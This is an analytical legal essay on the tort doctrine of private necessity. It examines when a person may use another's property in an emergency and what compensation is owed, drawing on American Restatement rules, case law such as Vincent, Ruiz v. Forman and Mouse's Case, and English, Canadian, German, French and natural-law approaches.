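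Ordinary self-defence already covers some of the disputed situations. An owner has no right to strike a privileged entrant, and the entrant may defend himself if attacked. Even Christie is not disturbed by the idea that Ploof might have used force to keep his sloop tied up. The claimed privilege matters most when the owner merely stands in the doorway or keeps hold of the insulin, because the person in danger must then use force first. Neither the drafters nor Christie found a case that allowed this.

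The drafters' argument is strong when someone will die within minutes, because a right to sue the owner later is no use to a person who has frozen to death on the doorstep. It is much weaker when only property is at stake. If Cohan's neighbour wrongly keeps him from saving a boat or a fence, money can compensate for most of the loss, and there is little reason to let him use force against anyone. The Restatement's wording does not distinguish between these cases, but a court deciding the question for the first time would do well to do so.

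### When the privilege ends

In *Broad v. Anderson*, the Massachusetts court said that rights of entry arising from necessity "must be limited by that necessity". The skipper may stay at the dock only until it is safe to leave. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, based on the sick cattle buyer's case, a visitor who falls helplessly ill on a very cold night may remain in the house until someone can arrange to move him to other shelter.

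Several early cases that Cohan collects apply this to people who had lost any other right to be where they were. In 1909 a Texas court held that the inconvenience of keeping a railway station open did not justify sending a woman who had missed her train out into a storm. In 1901 an Iowa court held that a landlord could not enforce an eviction while a member of the tenant's family was too ill to move safely. The torts scholar Francis Bohlen, whose 1926 article gave "incomplete privilege" its standard treatment, used the example of a tramp stealing a ride on an express train. The railway may put him off at the next stop, but not while the train is moving at fifty miles an hour.

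Danger to other people can end the privilege early. In a 1908 Michigan case, a janitor had lost his job and with it his right to live in the building, and a member of his family had a contagious disease. Moving the patient was dangerous, but the court held that the landlord could do it if the danger to the other residents was greater.

The emergency also limits what a person may do once inside, so a hiker who shelters in a cabin may not go through the owner's desk. The US Supreme Court has stressed that police who enter a home to give emergency aid may not search beyond what the emergency and their own safety reasonably require. According to the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Restatement*, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that this rule matched section 197 and the limits on it in section 214.

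Section 197 contains no exception for people who got themselves into danger. Cohan and Christie both consider the actor's fault when they discuss payment. Cohan thinks the backpacker should pay "all the more so" if he was reckless in getting stranded, and Christie's argument that people who save lives owe nothing applies only if the danger was not their fault. Fault seems to belong in the question of payment, because if carelessness cancelled the permission to use another's property, a dock owner could push a careless sailor's boat back into the storm, even with the sailor's children on board.

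### Poverty and homelessness

Hunger and cold can be as dangerous as a storm, but courts have mostly refused to let poor people rely on necessity. In the leading English case, *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), people in desperate need of housing moved into empty council houses. The Court of Appeal rejected their plea of necessity because their plight was "an obstinate and longstanding state of affairs" rather than an immediate threat. It also held that politicians, not judges, should decide what to do with empty council houses.

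Lord Denning, who presided, also warned that people would imagine or invent a need in order to get in, and that each would claim his need was greater than the next man's. He concluded that courts must refuse the plea "to the hungry and the homeless" and trust charity to relieve them.

Denning's worry about false claims isn't a very good reason for a special rule, because anyone, including a boat owner, can invent an emergency, and courts deal with this by asking for evidence. The point about duration is better, because a privilege that lasts as long as the danger would have no foreseeable end for a person with nowhere to live, and the owner might lose the house for years.

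That reasoning does not apply to a single freezing night. According to Harvard Law School's *Homeless persons may raise defense of necessity to criminal trespass charges* (2016), David Magadini, a homeless man in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, had seven convictions for sleeping in the lobbies and hallways of commercial buildings. The state's highest court ruled that he should have been allowed to argue to a jury that the winter cold made his entries necessary. A local shelter had barred him in the past, which matters because someone who can go to a shelter does not need to enter a stranger's building. The case was criminal, so the court did not decide whether the buildings' owners could have removed him or sued him. But in a tort case, the same test would also distinguish a cold night from the lasting lack of a home.

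An older tradition gave the poor a broader right to take property. *The Stewardship Model of Necessity* (Graziano, 2023) describes a medieval view under which owners had to give from their excess, and the poor kept a right to take what owners neglected to give. Thomas Aquinas, whom Christie cites, allowed a needy person in imminent danger to take from another's surplus. Christie replies that no modern society could tolerate this in its cities, and cites a Washington court that in 1933 upheld the convictions of people who had taken groceries in a riot during the Depression. He uses the point against the Restatement, asking why a lost backpacker may eat a stranger's food but a starving person in town may not. The most plausible answer is that people in town can usually ask for help elsewhere. Where they can't, the distinction is hard to defend.

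### Harm to people, and the newer Restatements

Sections 197 and 263 of the Restatement of Torts are about property, but one illustration in the 1934 version went further. In it, an injured man forced a driver to take him to hospital and owed the driver only for the bloodstains on the upholstery. Christie comments that this would have allowed kidnapping. The 1965 drafters replaced the illustration with one about a scarf.

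The Third Restatement's volume on intentional torts to persons now covers battery, assault, false imprisonment and a newly named tort, purposeful infliction of bodily harm. American Law Institute members approved the text in May 2021 (Stier and Robinette, 2024), and the Institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026) announced its publication in April 2026. The tentative contents in the Institute's *Torts* list privileges for self-defence, defence of property, arrest and the discipline of children, but none for using property in an emergency or forcing a way past its owner.

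The American Law Institute's 2020 draft included a rule on force against a bystander, meaning someone who is not using or threatening force. The rule would have allowed force only where it was immediately necessary to avoid another person's attack and that attack was substantially more serious than the force used on the bystander. It would never have allowed deadly force. An owner who quietly blocks his doorway fits the definition of a bystander. On this wording, a woman fleeing a gunman could push past him, but a hiker fleeing a blizzard could not rely on the rule, because a blizzard is not another person's attack. This rule is narrower than the privilege the 1965 drafters claimed.

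Sections 197 and 263 remain the American Law Institute's official text on private necessity until it publishes replacements. Trespass and conversion belong to the unfinished Fourth Restatement of Property, whose trespass sections will also serve as part of the Third Restatement of Torts. The plan in the Institute's *Property* includes a chapter on trespass to land and another on conversion and trespass to personal property. The Institute's public summary of the drafts approved up to 2025 does not mention necessity. The latest draft, which members approved in May 2026, deals with co-ownership, leasing and mortgages (*Annual Meeting Daily Update*, 2026). The project was still under way in the autumn, with a drafting meeting scheduled for 23 October.

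## What does the person who acted owe afterwards?

A person who uses another's property out of private necessity must compensate the owner for any harm he does, even if he acted sensibly, but owes nothing if he does no harm. Section 197 of the Second Restatement covers harm to the possessor's interests in the land "or connected with it", including buildings, crops and other belongings. Section 263 applies the same rule to chattels.

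In an ordinary trespass case described by the New York State courts, the jury awarded the owner no compensation, but the trial judge ordered each of two defendants to pay $1 in nominal damages, as well as punitive damages. Someone who acted from necessity owes neither kind of damages, but he has to prove the necessity, as a model jury instruction for California requires (Justia, *CACI No. 2005. Affirmative Defense*, 2003).

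A person who acts out of necessity can also lose its protection by continuing to use someone else's property after the emergency ends. In *Currie v. Silvernale* (1919), which Cohan describes, a Minnesota mill owner built a bank of rocks and earth on his neighbour's land to stop water from cutting a new channel around his dam. The court accepted that an emergency might have justified his first entry. But he owed nominal damages for returning repeatedly to make repairs, and faced an injunction against further trespasses.

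*Arlowski v. Foglio* (1926), a Connecticut case, illustrates the exception for owners who caused the danger themselves. A farmer's cattle strayed through a fence that a neighbouring couple had failed to maintain. The couple locked the animals in their barn and refused to return them. The farmer came back for the cattle with a pistol, wounded the couple's dog when it attacked him, and fought with the couple. The court held that his entry was lawful and awarded damages to him and none to the couple. Cohan reads section 197 as leading to the same result. The exception does not provide for dividing the loss when the owner was only partly to blame, and it does not apply when a stranger caused the danger.

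Section 197 also requires payment only from someone who enters for his own benefit or a third person's. Someone who breaks a window to put out a fire in the owner's kitchen therefore owes nothing for the window.

It is less clear what travellers owe when they leave a blocked road and cross private land. Cohan and Christie both write that travellers must pay for any harm. But the Restatement of Restitution, a 1937 companion volume on unjust enrichment, exempts them from the duty to pay that it sets out (Sussmann reprints the section). An 1851 Massachusetts decision, *Campbell v. Race*, gives the exemption some support. The judges accepted the defence of a man who had driven around snowdrifts through a neighbour's fields without doing unnecessary damage, and described such use as an incidental burden on all property.

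### The gate, the extinguisher and the barn

Suppose a farmer's $40,000 barn catches fire. To save it, he breaks his neighbour's gate, which costs $300 to replace, and empties the neighbour's extinguisher, which costs $60 to refill.

If the farmer pays for the harm done, he owes $360. If he pays a fair hire charge, he owes what people normally pay to use such things, perhaps $20 for the extinguisher and $10 for crossing the yard. If he pays a share of the benefit, he could owe much more, though it is hard to say what the share should be. A tenth of the barn's value would be $4,000. The table shows how the three measures differ if the facts change.

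| Measure | Barn saved | Barn burns down anyway | Barn saved by crossing the yard, with nothing broken or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | $360 | $360 | $0 |
| Hire charge | $30 | $30 | $10 |
| A tenth of the benefit | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

The cases support payment for harm done. The shipowner in *Vincent* had to pay $500 because that was the damage to the dock, and the judges did not consider the ship's value. In the Restatement's example of the patient who takes medicine from an unwilling pharmacist, the patient owes the value of the medicine. A Pennsylvania court took a similar approach in *Forster v. Juniata Bridge Co.* (1851), after a flood left part of a bridge on a man's island. He was entitled to take the wreckage apart, but he had to pay for the timber he used in his own buildings.

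A hire charge has little support. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*, the judges came closest to one in their example of the sick cattle buyer and the "reasonable worth" of his lodging and care. But the host in that example provides a service, and the judges did not add a mooring fee to the $500. A hire charge would also make people pay for harmless entries, which Bohlen's account of the incomplete privilege rules out. The two measures could overlap if the emergency cost the owner income. If a dock owner had to turn away a paying boat because the skipper was in the berth, the lost fee would probably count as harm.

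The case for owing a share of the benefit is weaker still. Even Sussmann, who thinks the duty to pay rests on unjust enrichment, gives an example in which a person who does $5,000 of damage to save property worth $15,000 has to pay only for the damage. The Restatement of Restitution likewise sets the payment at "the amount of harm done".

The maritime rule of general average divides a loss, although it can look like a way of sharing the benefit. When a crew throws one merchant's cargo overboard to save a ship, the owners of the ship and the surviving cargo contribute to the merchant's loss in proportion to what they had at stake. The English judge Patrick Devlin doubted that the rule could apply to a third party with no stake in the voyage, and the farmer's neighbour likewise had no stake in the barn.

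### Ruiz v. Forman

There are few clear examples of American courts applying the Restatement's rule. Christie found only one case that plainly follows the 1965 version, a Texas dispute over $270.

In February 1973 Armando Ruiz was driving along Alameda Street in El Paso when a truck just ahead of him swerved into his lane. He braked and turned right, lost control on the gravel shoulder, and hit a sign and other property on premises leased by Roy Forman. A jury found that Ruiz had not been negligent and put the damage at $270. The trial judge still ordered him to pay, and the Court of Civil Appeals agreed. Ward (1974) gave two reasons in *Ruiz v. Forman*.

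The first was section 197. The parties had agreed that the truck forced Ruiz to swerve, which suggested that he had entered Forman's land on purpose. Justice Ward compared him to a canoeist in one of the Restatement's illustrations, who drags his canoe onto a stranger's dock in a storm and must pay for the damage to the dock. Ward wrote that a person who enters intentionally must pay, even if he enters to save his life.

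But Ruiz had testified that he meant only to avoid the truck and then lost control. Under section 166 of the Restatement, a person who enters land by accident and without negligence is not ordinarily liable for the damage. Ward held that Ruiz was liable anyway, because under Texas law it was enough that he had deliberately turned the wheel. The Texas Supreme Court had applied the same rule to a contractor who deliberately made a cut with an earth scraper and severed a buried telephone cable.

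This second reason makes *Ruiz* a weaker authority for the duty to pay after private necessity. Christie notes that Texas was then in a minority and that most states would not have made a driver pay for losing control without negligence. In those states, a driver who steers across a lawn to avoid a crash would owe for the flowerbeds under section 197, while a driver who skids across it without negligence would owe nothing. The court in *Vincent* drew the same line between holding a ship against a dock and drifting into one.

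Other American courts have made defendants pay without accepting that they had any privilege to act. In *Latta v. New Orleans & N.W. Ry.* (1912), railway workers and others pushed two burning cotton wagons away from a depot, and one of them set fire to the plaintiff's timber. The Supreme Court of Louisiana held that the railway had no right to sacrifice someone else's property to save its own. A New Jersey court ruled similarly in 1933 against a company that had cast a burning oil barge adrift from its dock. The owners could recover their losses, as they could have under section 197, but on the courts' view they could also lawfully have tried to stop the defendants.

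### Emergency landings

In another of the Restatement's illustrations, a careful pilot makes a forced landing in a field to save himself and his plane, and must pay for any damage to crops or buildings. Cohan thinks American courts have departed from this rule, and his main example is *Boyd v. White* (1954). Shortly after take-off in California, the pilot's engine began to fail. He headed for a baseball field but lost height and crashed into the plaintiff's house before reaching it. The court held that the pilot and the plane's owner would be liable only for negligence or for a defect in the plane.

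That decision is easier to reconcile with the Restatement than Cohan suggests, because the pilot meant to land on the baseball field, not on the house. Later trespass claims failed for a similar reason, as the pilots could not control where their aircraft fell. In a 1961 New York case, an airliner had fallen on an apartment building after colliding with another in mid-air. In a 1995 federal case, an airliner had run out of fuel while waiting to land and come down in a garden on Long Island.

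*Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Co.* (1987) is harder to explain in this way. A plane ran out of fuel near Seattle, and its pilot crash-landed and damaged a garage. Cohan notes that the pilot could apparently still steer, so the landing may have been partly deliberate. The Washington Supreme Court held that the garage's owner had to prove negligence. A dissenting judge would have put the loss on the person who chose to fly "for his own purpose and benefit", which is close to the usual reason for making the skipper pay for the dock. But the case was argued over whether flying itself should carry strict liability, not over necessity. None of these cases involved a pilot who landed where he intended and damaged the crops there, so they do not really test the Restatement's illustration.

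In some states, statutes largely settle this question for aircraft operators by making them strictly liable for damage on the ground. Cohan listed six such states in 2007: Delaware, Hawaii, Minnesota, New Jersey, South Carolina and Vermont. The Second Restatement contains a similar rule, but the Third left the issue open because crashes had become rare and usually involved negligence.

### Saving someone else's property

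Suppose a passing cyclist, rather than the farmer, breaks the gate and uses the extinguisher to save the barn. The first Restatement required payment from people who protected their own interests, but took no position on people who acted for a third person. The second Restatement made both groups liable. The cyclist therefore owes the neighbour $360, although he gained nothing. Section 197 does not require the farmer to pay.

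The Restatement of Restitution had already put the duty on rescuers in 1937. This was odd, because restitution normally makes someone give up or pay for a gain, and the cyclist has none. Bohlen argued that the cost should fall on the person "whose interests are advanced by the act", which would be the farmer. Sussmann similarly thinks a defendant should be liable for benefiting from the act, not for doing it. Christie calls the 1965 rule ludicrous when the rescuer was in no danger himself, and reports that Bohlen and the torts scholar Robert Keeton had doubts about making rescuers pay.

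The cyclist may be able to recover the $360 from the farmer. Under another section of the Restatement of Restitution, which Christie quotes, someone who confers a benefit without being asked usually cannot claim payment for it, unless the action was necessary to protect the other person's interests. If a court applied that exception here, the cyclist could pay the neighbour and then claim the money from the farmer, though he would bear the risk that the farmer could not or would not pay. Letting the neighbour claim directly from the farmer would be simpler and closer to Bohlen's reasoning.

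### When the owner is never paid

In O'Brien's example in *Vincent*, a starving man had to pay for what he took only "when he became able to do so", so poverty delays payment without cancelling the debt. Neither section 197 nor section 263 requires a person to have money, or to offer any, before using someone else's property. The owner therefore bears the risk of not being paid. If a lost hiker eats the food in a cabin and leaves without giving a name, the cabin's owner has a valid claim but does not know whom to sue.

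Some philosophers have suggested that failing to pay changes the moral character of the original act. Christie reports that Joel Feinberg and Jules Coleman hold that the hiker who breaks in only infringes the owner's right, but violates it if the owner receives no compensation. Keeton's similar idea of "conditional fault" treats using the property as acceptable on condition that the user pays for the harm. Simons (2018), in *Self-Defense, Necessity, and the Duty to Compensate, in Law and Morality*, thinks this idea helps explain why someone who acted reasonably must pay.

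Under section 197, the privilege depends on the emergency and not on later payment. Otherwise, a break-in during a January blizzard could become wrongful in March because a cheque failed to arrive. Putnam's caretaker had to decide during the storm whether he could untie the sloop, and he had no way of knowing whether Ploof would later pay for any damage. It makes more sense to treat a refusal to pay as a separate wrong that leaves the entry lawful. Ward took much the same view in *Ruiz*, where he placed any moral fault in the refusal to pay and not in the swerve.

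It is harder to blame a hiker who cannot pay than one who refuses to. Christie, who denies that there is a legal duty to pay when a life was at stake, thinks what a survivor morally owes depends on the circumstances. He asks whether a nearly penniless person must spend his last nickel on partial compensation, and suggests an expression of gratitude may sometimes be enough. An offer of money might even insult a wealthy owner. The Restatement makes no such allowances, so the cabin's owner can claim the value of the food whether or not the hiker can afford it.

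## Is payment owed when a life was saved, and do all legal systems agree?

The Restatement extends the duty to pay from *Vincent*, a dispute about saving a ship, to people who damage property to save a life. Christie argues that there was almost no legal authority for this extension. In his view, someone who destroys another's property to save a life owes nothing if neither he nor the person he saved was legally at fault for the danger. The torts scholar Stephen Sugarman opposes payment on moral grounds, while Christie relies mainly on court decisions.

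Christie's rule covers property that someone damages or destroys, but not property they take and use. He thinks Hal, the diabetic in Coleman's example, owes the value of the insulin he takes, even if he would have died without it. On this view, a stranded hiker would presumably owe nothing for the window he broke to get into a cabin, but would owe for the food he ate. Christie also counts burning the furniture for warmth as consumption. That makes the distinction hard to defend, because the owner loses a burned chair as completely as a broken window, and the hiker needed both to survive.

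### What the precedents decided

The oldest of Christie's precedents is *Mouse's Case*, reported by the English judge Edward Coke. Coke dates it to the autumn of 1608, though lawyers usually cite it as a 1609 case. A ferryman took 47 passengers aboard his barge at Gravesend, bound for London. When a storm blew up, the passengers threw a hogshead of wine and other heavy things overboard to keep the barge afloat. One of them threw out a casket containing £113 that belonged to a passenger named Mouse, who sued him for trespass. Mouse lost after the evidence showed that the passengers would have drowned if the cargo had stayed on board.

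The judges added that if the ferryman had overloaded the barge, the owners of the goods could sue him. But if the storm alone caused the danger, they said, "every one ought to bear his losse" to save a man's life. The decision is awkward for the Restatement's drafters, who cited it among their few authorities for section 263 even though the owner got nothing. According to Christie, neither edition of the Restatement cites a case in which a court awarded compensation for property destroyed to save a life.

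Mouse's position differed from a dock owner's, however. He was on the barge, so the passenger who threw out his casket was helping to save his life too. The casket would have gone down with the barge, so he lost little that he would otherwise have kept. Putnam was in no danger, and his dock would have survived if the sloop had drifted away. A defender of the Restatement can therefore accept the result in *Mouse's Case* and still expect Ploof to pay for a broken dock.

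Mouse also did not argue for an incomplete privilege, under which the passenger would have to pay even if the danger was real. He replied to the defence only that the passenger had acted wrongly and without the necessity he claimed, and the evidence went against Mouse on that point.

Coke explained the result by comparing throwing out the casket with pulling down a house to stop a fire, and wrote that preserving a man's life is a public good. In modern American terms, this is close to treating the case as public necessity, under which the actor usually owes nothing. That is reasonable for a barge carrying 47 people. But if saving any one person counts as a public good, private necessity would cover little except the protection of property, and the Restatement does not divide the two privileges that way.

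Christie's best precedent is the much more recent case of the tanker *Inverpool*, which ran aground in a river estuary. Oil was discharged to refloat the ship before its hull broke, which would have endangered the crew as well as the ship and cargo. The oil fouled the foreshore at Southport, and the town's corporation sued for the cleanup cost. It was the first oil pollution case to reach the House of Lords, according to *Inverpool* (2025), an account by Penningtons Manches Cooper, a law firm that acted in the case.

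The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, accepted the defence of necessity. He wrote that the safety of lives and the safety of property "are beyond comparison", and that saving life had always justified whatever damage was needed. In another passage, which Sussmann reprints, he was unwilling to hold "without further consideration" that a man may damage another's property, without paying, merely to save his own. Devlin therefore distinguished saving lives from saving property, which the Restatement treats alike. The objections to relying on Mouse's Case do not apply here, because the corporation had no stake in the voyage and its foreshore would have stayed clean if the tanker had not discharged its oil.

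Christie overstates the House of Lords' decision in *Southport Corporation v. Esso Petroleum Company, Ltd* (1955) by writing that it "unequivocally reaffirmed" the principle that nobody pays when property is sacrificed for life. The Court of Appeal had reversed Devlin's decision, according to ICLR, a publisher of English law reports. The Lords then found for the shipowners on a narrower point. The headnote to the Lords' decision attributes the stranding to faulty steering gear, caused by a fractured stern frame. Nobody knew what had caused the fracture. The corporation had pleaded that the master was negligent but had not pleaded any defect in the ship, and the question was whether the owners had to disprove negligence anyway. Sussmann concludes that the case was decided on negligence alone.

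Negligence mattered because, as Lord Justice Denning pointed out in the Court of Appeal, a person cannot rely on an emergency he caused by his own fault. If the corporation had pleaded and proved that the owners carelessly sent a defective ship to sea, the owners could not have used the danger to the crew as a defence. The Lords' decision is thus good authority that a shipowner not proven to be at fault did not have to pay for the oil, but weaker authority that saving a life removes a duty to pay that would otherwise exist.

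In *Newcomb v. Tisdale* (1881), Christie's main American precedent, lives, land and crops were all said to be in danger. In December 1879 the Sacramento River was exceptionally high at Wilkin's Slough, a natural outlet that had once carried between a tenth and a sixth of the river's high water. A reclamation district had built a levee across the slough. East bank residents crossed the river and cut the levee, and the water overflowed the slough and ruined crops on the west side. A jury awarded the crop owners $1,000, but a majority of the California Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had in effect told the jury to disregard the defence of necessity.

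Christie reads this decision as denying compensation to the crop owners. Strictly, it did not, because the judges ordered a new trial, and a second jury could have found that cutting the levee was unnecessary. But his reading has some support, because the majority evidently thought that necessity, if proved, would affect the award. If necessity had made the act lawful but left the duty to pay in place, the crop owners could have kept their $1,000 whether or not the jury heard the defence.

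They may have had public necessity in mind, however. The defendants pleaded that they were preventing a "public calamity", because the river threatened to flood the country for miles and endanger the people living there. The Restatement also excuses payment in that situation. There was also evidence that the levee had raised the water on the east side by three or four feet, so it was arguably part of the danger. The majority opinion is a few paragraphs long and refers only to an urgent necessity to save life and property, so it is hard to draw a rule about private rescuers from it.

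Two judges dissented. Justice Myrick wrote that the defendants could not lawfully destroy the crops merely to save their own property, and he did not believe that lives were at stake. He reasoned that if the defendants could cross a flooded river to the side that was then safe, they could have taken their families with them. Christie cites the case as evidence against a privilege to destroy property to save property, but only the dissenters in the California Supreme Court rejected such a privilege.

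In *Gilbert v. Stone* (1648), the defendant took a horse in fear of his life after twelve armed men threatened him, and the court still made him pay. The case is a problem for the Restatement and for Christie, who states that the few cases on the point have all refused compensation. Christie could answer that Stone took the horse for other people's criminal purposes and did not destroy it to escape a natural danger. The driver in *Ruiz v. Forman* also had to pay, but partly because of Texas's unusual rule on trespass.

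Christie therefore shows that the drafters stated a rule as settled law when courts had hardly ever applied it in cases where lives were in danger. His evidence that courts had settled on the opposite rule is weaker. Of his cases, only Devlin's trial judgment clearly refused payment to an outsider who was in no danger and would otherwise have suffered no loss, and the appeals were decided on a different question.

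### General average

Christie also relies on general average, the maritime rule for sharing the loss of cargo thrown overboard. Each owner's share is the loss multiplied by the value of that owner's property, divided by the total value at risk.

Suppose a ship worth $600,000 is carrying one merchant's cargo worth $300,000 and another's worth $100,000. In a storm the crew throw the $100,000 cargo overboard, and the ship reaches port with the rest. The loss is a tenth of the $1 million at risk, so each owner bears a tenth of the value of his property. The shipowner pays $60,000 and the first merchant pays $30,000. The second merchant receives that $90,000 and bears the remaining $10,000. The sailors and passengers pay nothing for their lives, even if they would all have drowned had the cargo stayed aboard.

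Christie thinks that last feature confirms that nobody owes money for being saved. But the merchant whose cargo went overboard does get most of his money back. Under this rule, the owners of the barge and the surviving goods in *Mouse's Case* would have had to contribute to the cost of the casket, and Christie accepts that they would have to today if the case arose under American admiralty law. In the English decision, Mouse bore the whole loss. Sussmann treats the difference as one between storms at sea and storms on a river.

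General average supports part of Christie's position, because if the ship and all the cargo sink and only the people survive, the survivors do not have to compensate anyone. One practical reason may be that a life, unlike a hull, has no market price. But it does not follow that a dock owner should bear the loss, because in general average, as Christie notes, the sacrificed cargo would have been lost anyway, while a dock damaged by a stranger's boat would usually have survived the storm.

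Two treaties on salvage, signed in 1910 and 1989, also provide that people whose lives are saved owe no remuneration, though both leave national law on this point unaffected. Under the 1989 treaty, a person who saves lives can still claim a share of what others earn for saving the ship or cargo or for limiting pollution. Both treaties concern the fee for a rescue, not compensation for a third person's property that the rescuer destroyed.

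### England and Canada

American, English, Canadian, German and French law differ on whether payment depends on fault and whether danger to life matters. The table gives the usual position for someone who damaged an innocent owner's property in an emergency they were not to blame for.

| | Only property was in danger | A life was in danger |
|---|---|---|
| American Restatement | Pays | Pays |
| England | Probably pays nothing, though Devlin doubted this | Pays nothing |
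| Canada, outside Quebec | Probably pays nothing | Probably pays nothing |
| Germany | Pays | Pays, on the wording of the Civil Code |
| France | May have to give up the benefit | Disputed, but probably pays nothing |

Sussmann, writing in 1967, concluded that English judges treated private necessity as a complete defence. In *Cope v. Sharpe* (1912), a man burned heather on the plaintiff's land to stop a fire there from reaching land where his employer had shooting rights. The Court of Appeal held that he was justified, although the fire threatened the employer's sport and not anyone's life. This goes further than Christie, who denies that a private person may destroy someone else's property to save property. But the English position was never very firm. Sussmann cites one textbook that called the authority scanty and a reviewer who denied that the defence existed.

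The English approach follows from the idea that people should pay only for harm that is their fault. Dumont's *The Doctrine of Incomplete Privilege* (1967) quotes the textbook writer John Salmond, who argued that compensation moves a loss from one person to another without reducing it. In his view, the loss should stay where it falls unless moving it serves some purpose, usually to punish wrongful intent or negligence. A skipper who did the right thing in a storm deserves no punishment, so on this reasoning he should not pay.

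Sussmann describes the result as an "impasse". English judges first decide whether the act was lawful. If it was, the owner may neither resist it nor recover money, and if it wasn't, the owner may do both. The American writer Thomas Cooley reasoned the same way in the nineteenth century, arguing that if a person must pay for entering land, the entry must be unlawful and the occupier may resist it. The incomplete privilege separates the two rights, so the owner may not resist but is still owed payment.

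English judges have sometimes been uneasy about denying the owner compensation. Dumont quotes a 1960 judgment in which the court thought the law might have failed if it offered "no remedy for the deliberate act of one person" that damages another's property. Devlin also had doubts about denying compensation when the damage was done to save property. Sussmann adds that English courts have had few chances to decide a case like *Vincent* because an 1847 Act already makes shipowners liable for damage to harbours and piers, in his reading without proof of fault. An English dock owner might therefore recover his $500 under the statute, even though he would get nothing at common law.

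In the Canadian case of the *Sir John Crosbie*, a coal ship at a Newfoundland wharf, the trial judge found that casting off would have put the crew as well as the ship in grave danger. According to Dumont, other experienced captains testified that the ship could have left safely, but the judge preferred the evidence of the captain who had been there.

The danger to the crew was one reason the captain was prudent to stay, and because he was prudent, there was no negligence and no liability. The danger did not create a special exemption for saving life. The Exchequer Court said it found no support for a rule of absolute liability in such a situation. On that approach, the result would have been the same if only the ship had been at risk, as long as staying was still prudent.

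Sussmann would like Canadian courts to order payment in a suitable case but did not think this was one. The captain believed that trying to leave would probably damage both the ship and the wharf, so it is hard to say he saved one at the expense of the other. The wharf owner also owned the coal, and so benefited from having the ship there. Sussmann thought a better test case would involve a private wharf whose owner had no dealings with the ship, which is close to what happened in *Ploof*.

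### Germany and France

The German Civil Code, in force since 1900, distinguishes property that causes the danger from property that is useful for escaping it. Under section 228, which covers the first kind, a person may damage or destroy a thing that threatens him or someone else if this is necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. He has to pay only if the danger was his own fault. This section would cover a boat owner who fends off a drifting barge.

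The skipper at the dock would come under section 904 of the German code, because the dock threatens nobody. The owner may not forbid the interference if it is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened harm is, in the translation Christie uses, "disproportionally great" compared with the harm to the owner. The owner may demand compensation for his loss. This rule is essentially the American incomplete privilege, and Germany codified it a decade before *Vincent*.

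Section 904 is stricter than some American statements of the rule, which allow a person to act when the two interests are equal. In Christie's example of the Van Gogh and the family Bible, neither owner could easily show that his loss would be disproportionately greater, so each would probably have to leave the other's property alone. Christie also mentions a German commentator who dismissed outright the idea that a man could seize someone else's raincoat to protect his own suede coat in a sudden storm.

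Christie thinks it is "quite unclear" whether the German owner can claim compensation when the interference saved a life. The wording of the section offers little support for this doubt, since its sentence on compensation contains no exception for life, and he accepts that the section covers danger to life as well as property. His main reason for doubt is that Germany is a party to the 1910 treaty on salvage, which concerns rescuers' fees. Germany is better counted as a country that requires payment whether life or property was saved. The section does not specify whether the owner's claim is against the person who acted or the person who was saved.

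Under article 122-7 of the French Penal Code, a person who does what is necessary to protect someone, or some property, from a present or imminent danger is not criminally responsible, unless the means were out of proportion to the threat. This does not settle whether that person owes the owner of damaged property compensation. According to a standard French textbook by Gaston Stefani and colleagues, which Christie cites, France's highest ordinary court does not appear to accept that compensation is due when someone destroys property to save a life, though commentators continue to debate the point.

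When someone damages another person's property to save a ship or other property, the owner of the damaged property may be able to claim for unjust enrichment under French law. Sussmann explains that courts in France and Quebec tend to treat an avoided loss as a benefit that the defendant may have to pay for. In a 1905 Dunkirk case, a captain threw barrels of petrol overboard to keep his ship from sinking, and they damaged an oyster bed. The owner of the oysters won because the court found the captain at fault. The French jurist René Demogue disagreed that the captain was at fault, but thought the owner should still have won because the shipowner had gained at the oyster owner's expense.

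A captain on a foundering ship is usually trying to save his crew as well. If French courts excuse payment for saving life but require it for saving property, they need a way to handle cases where he saves both. General average offers one, because contributions are owed for the property saved but not for the lives. Christie's rule would excuse the captain altogether, so a shipowner could owe the full cost of the oysters if the crew were safe, but nothing if the same ship were saved while they were in danger.

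### Taking in extreme need

Not all older moral writers shared O'Brien's assumption in *Vincent* that a starving man who takes food must repay the owner later. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas argued that the human division of property cannot override the natural purpose of material things, which is to meet people's needs. Someone whose need is urgent and obvious, and who has no other remedy, may therefore take another's goods openly or secretly. Aquinas did not consider this theft, because the need makes what the person takes his own. He did not mention repayment in that passage, and his reasoning leaves little room for it, since a person owes nothing for using his own property.

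The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius reached a different conclusion in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He believed that people once held things in common, and that when they introduced private property they kept an exception for extreme necessity. In an emergency, the old right to use things revives. Grotius used this to explain why people on a ship running out of food must share their private stores, and why a man may pull down his neighbour's house to stop a fire.

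Grotius attached three conditions to this right. The person in need must first try other ways out, such as asking the owner or going to a magistrate. He may not take from an owner who is in equal need. He must also make restitution when he can. Some writers rejected the last condition, arguing that a person who uses his own right owes nothing for it. Grotius replied that this right is limited and includes a duty to repay from the start. His view is the closest these older texts come to an incomplete privilege.

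Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist who wrote half a century later, rejected the idea that common ownership revives. He thought the owner remains the owner but has a duty of humanity towards people in need, which normally nobody can enforce. But if a person is destitute through no fault of his own, and a rich owner will neither give nor sell him what he needs, he may take it by force or stealth. Pufendorf thought the taker should intend to pay when his fortunes improved. This makes more sense on Pufendorf's theory than on Aquinas's, because the goods never stopped belonging to someone else.

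Pufendorf was more exact about destroying one person's property to save another's. He held that whoever does so must pay the full price if the property would otherwise have survived, but only a share of the loss if it would have perished anyway. He was writing about dangers to property, but the same distinction would help in cases about saving life. Christie's rule treats all three owners alike, although Mouse's casket was about to sink with the barge, while Putnam's dock and the Southport foreshore were safe until someone used or polluted them.

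English law was less generous to the starving. In 1884 the judges in *Dudley and Stephens*, the prosecution of shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy, accepted Matthew Hale's older opinion that a starving man had no right to steal bread. John Locke had written that charity gives a person who cannot otherwise survive a title to another's surplus, but Christie questions whether Locke meant this right to continue once people live under a government.

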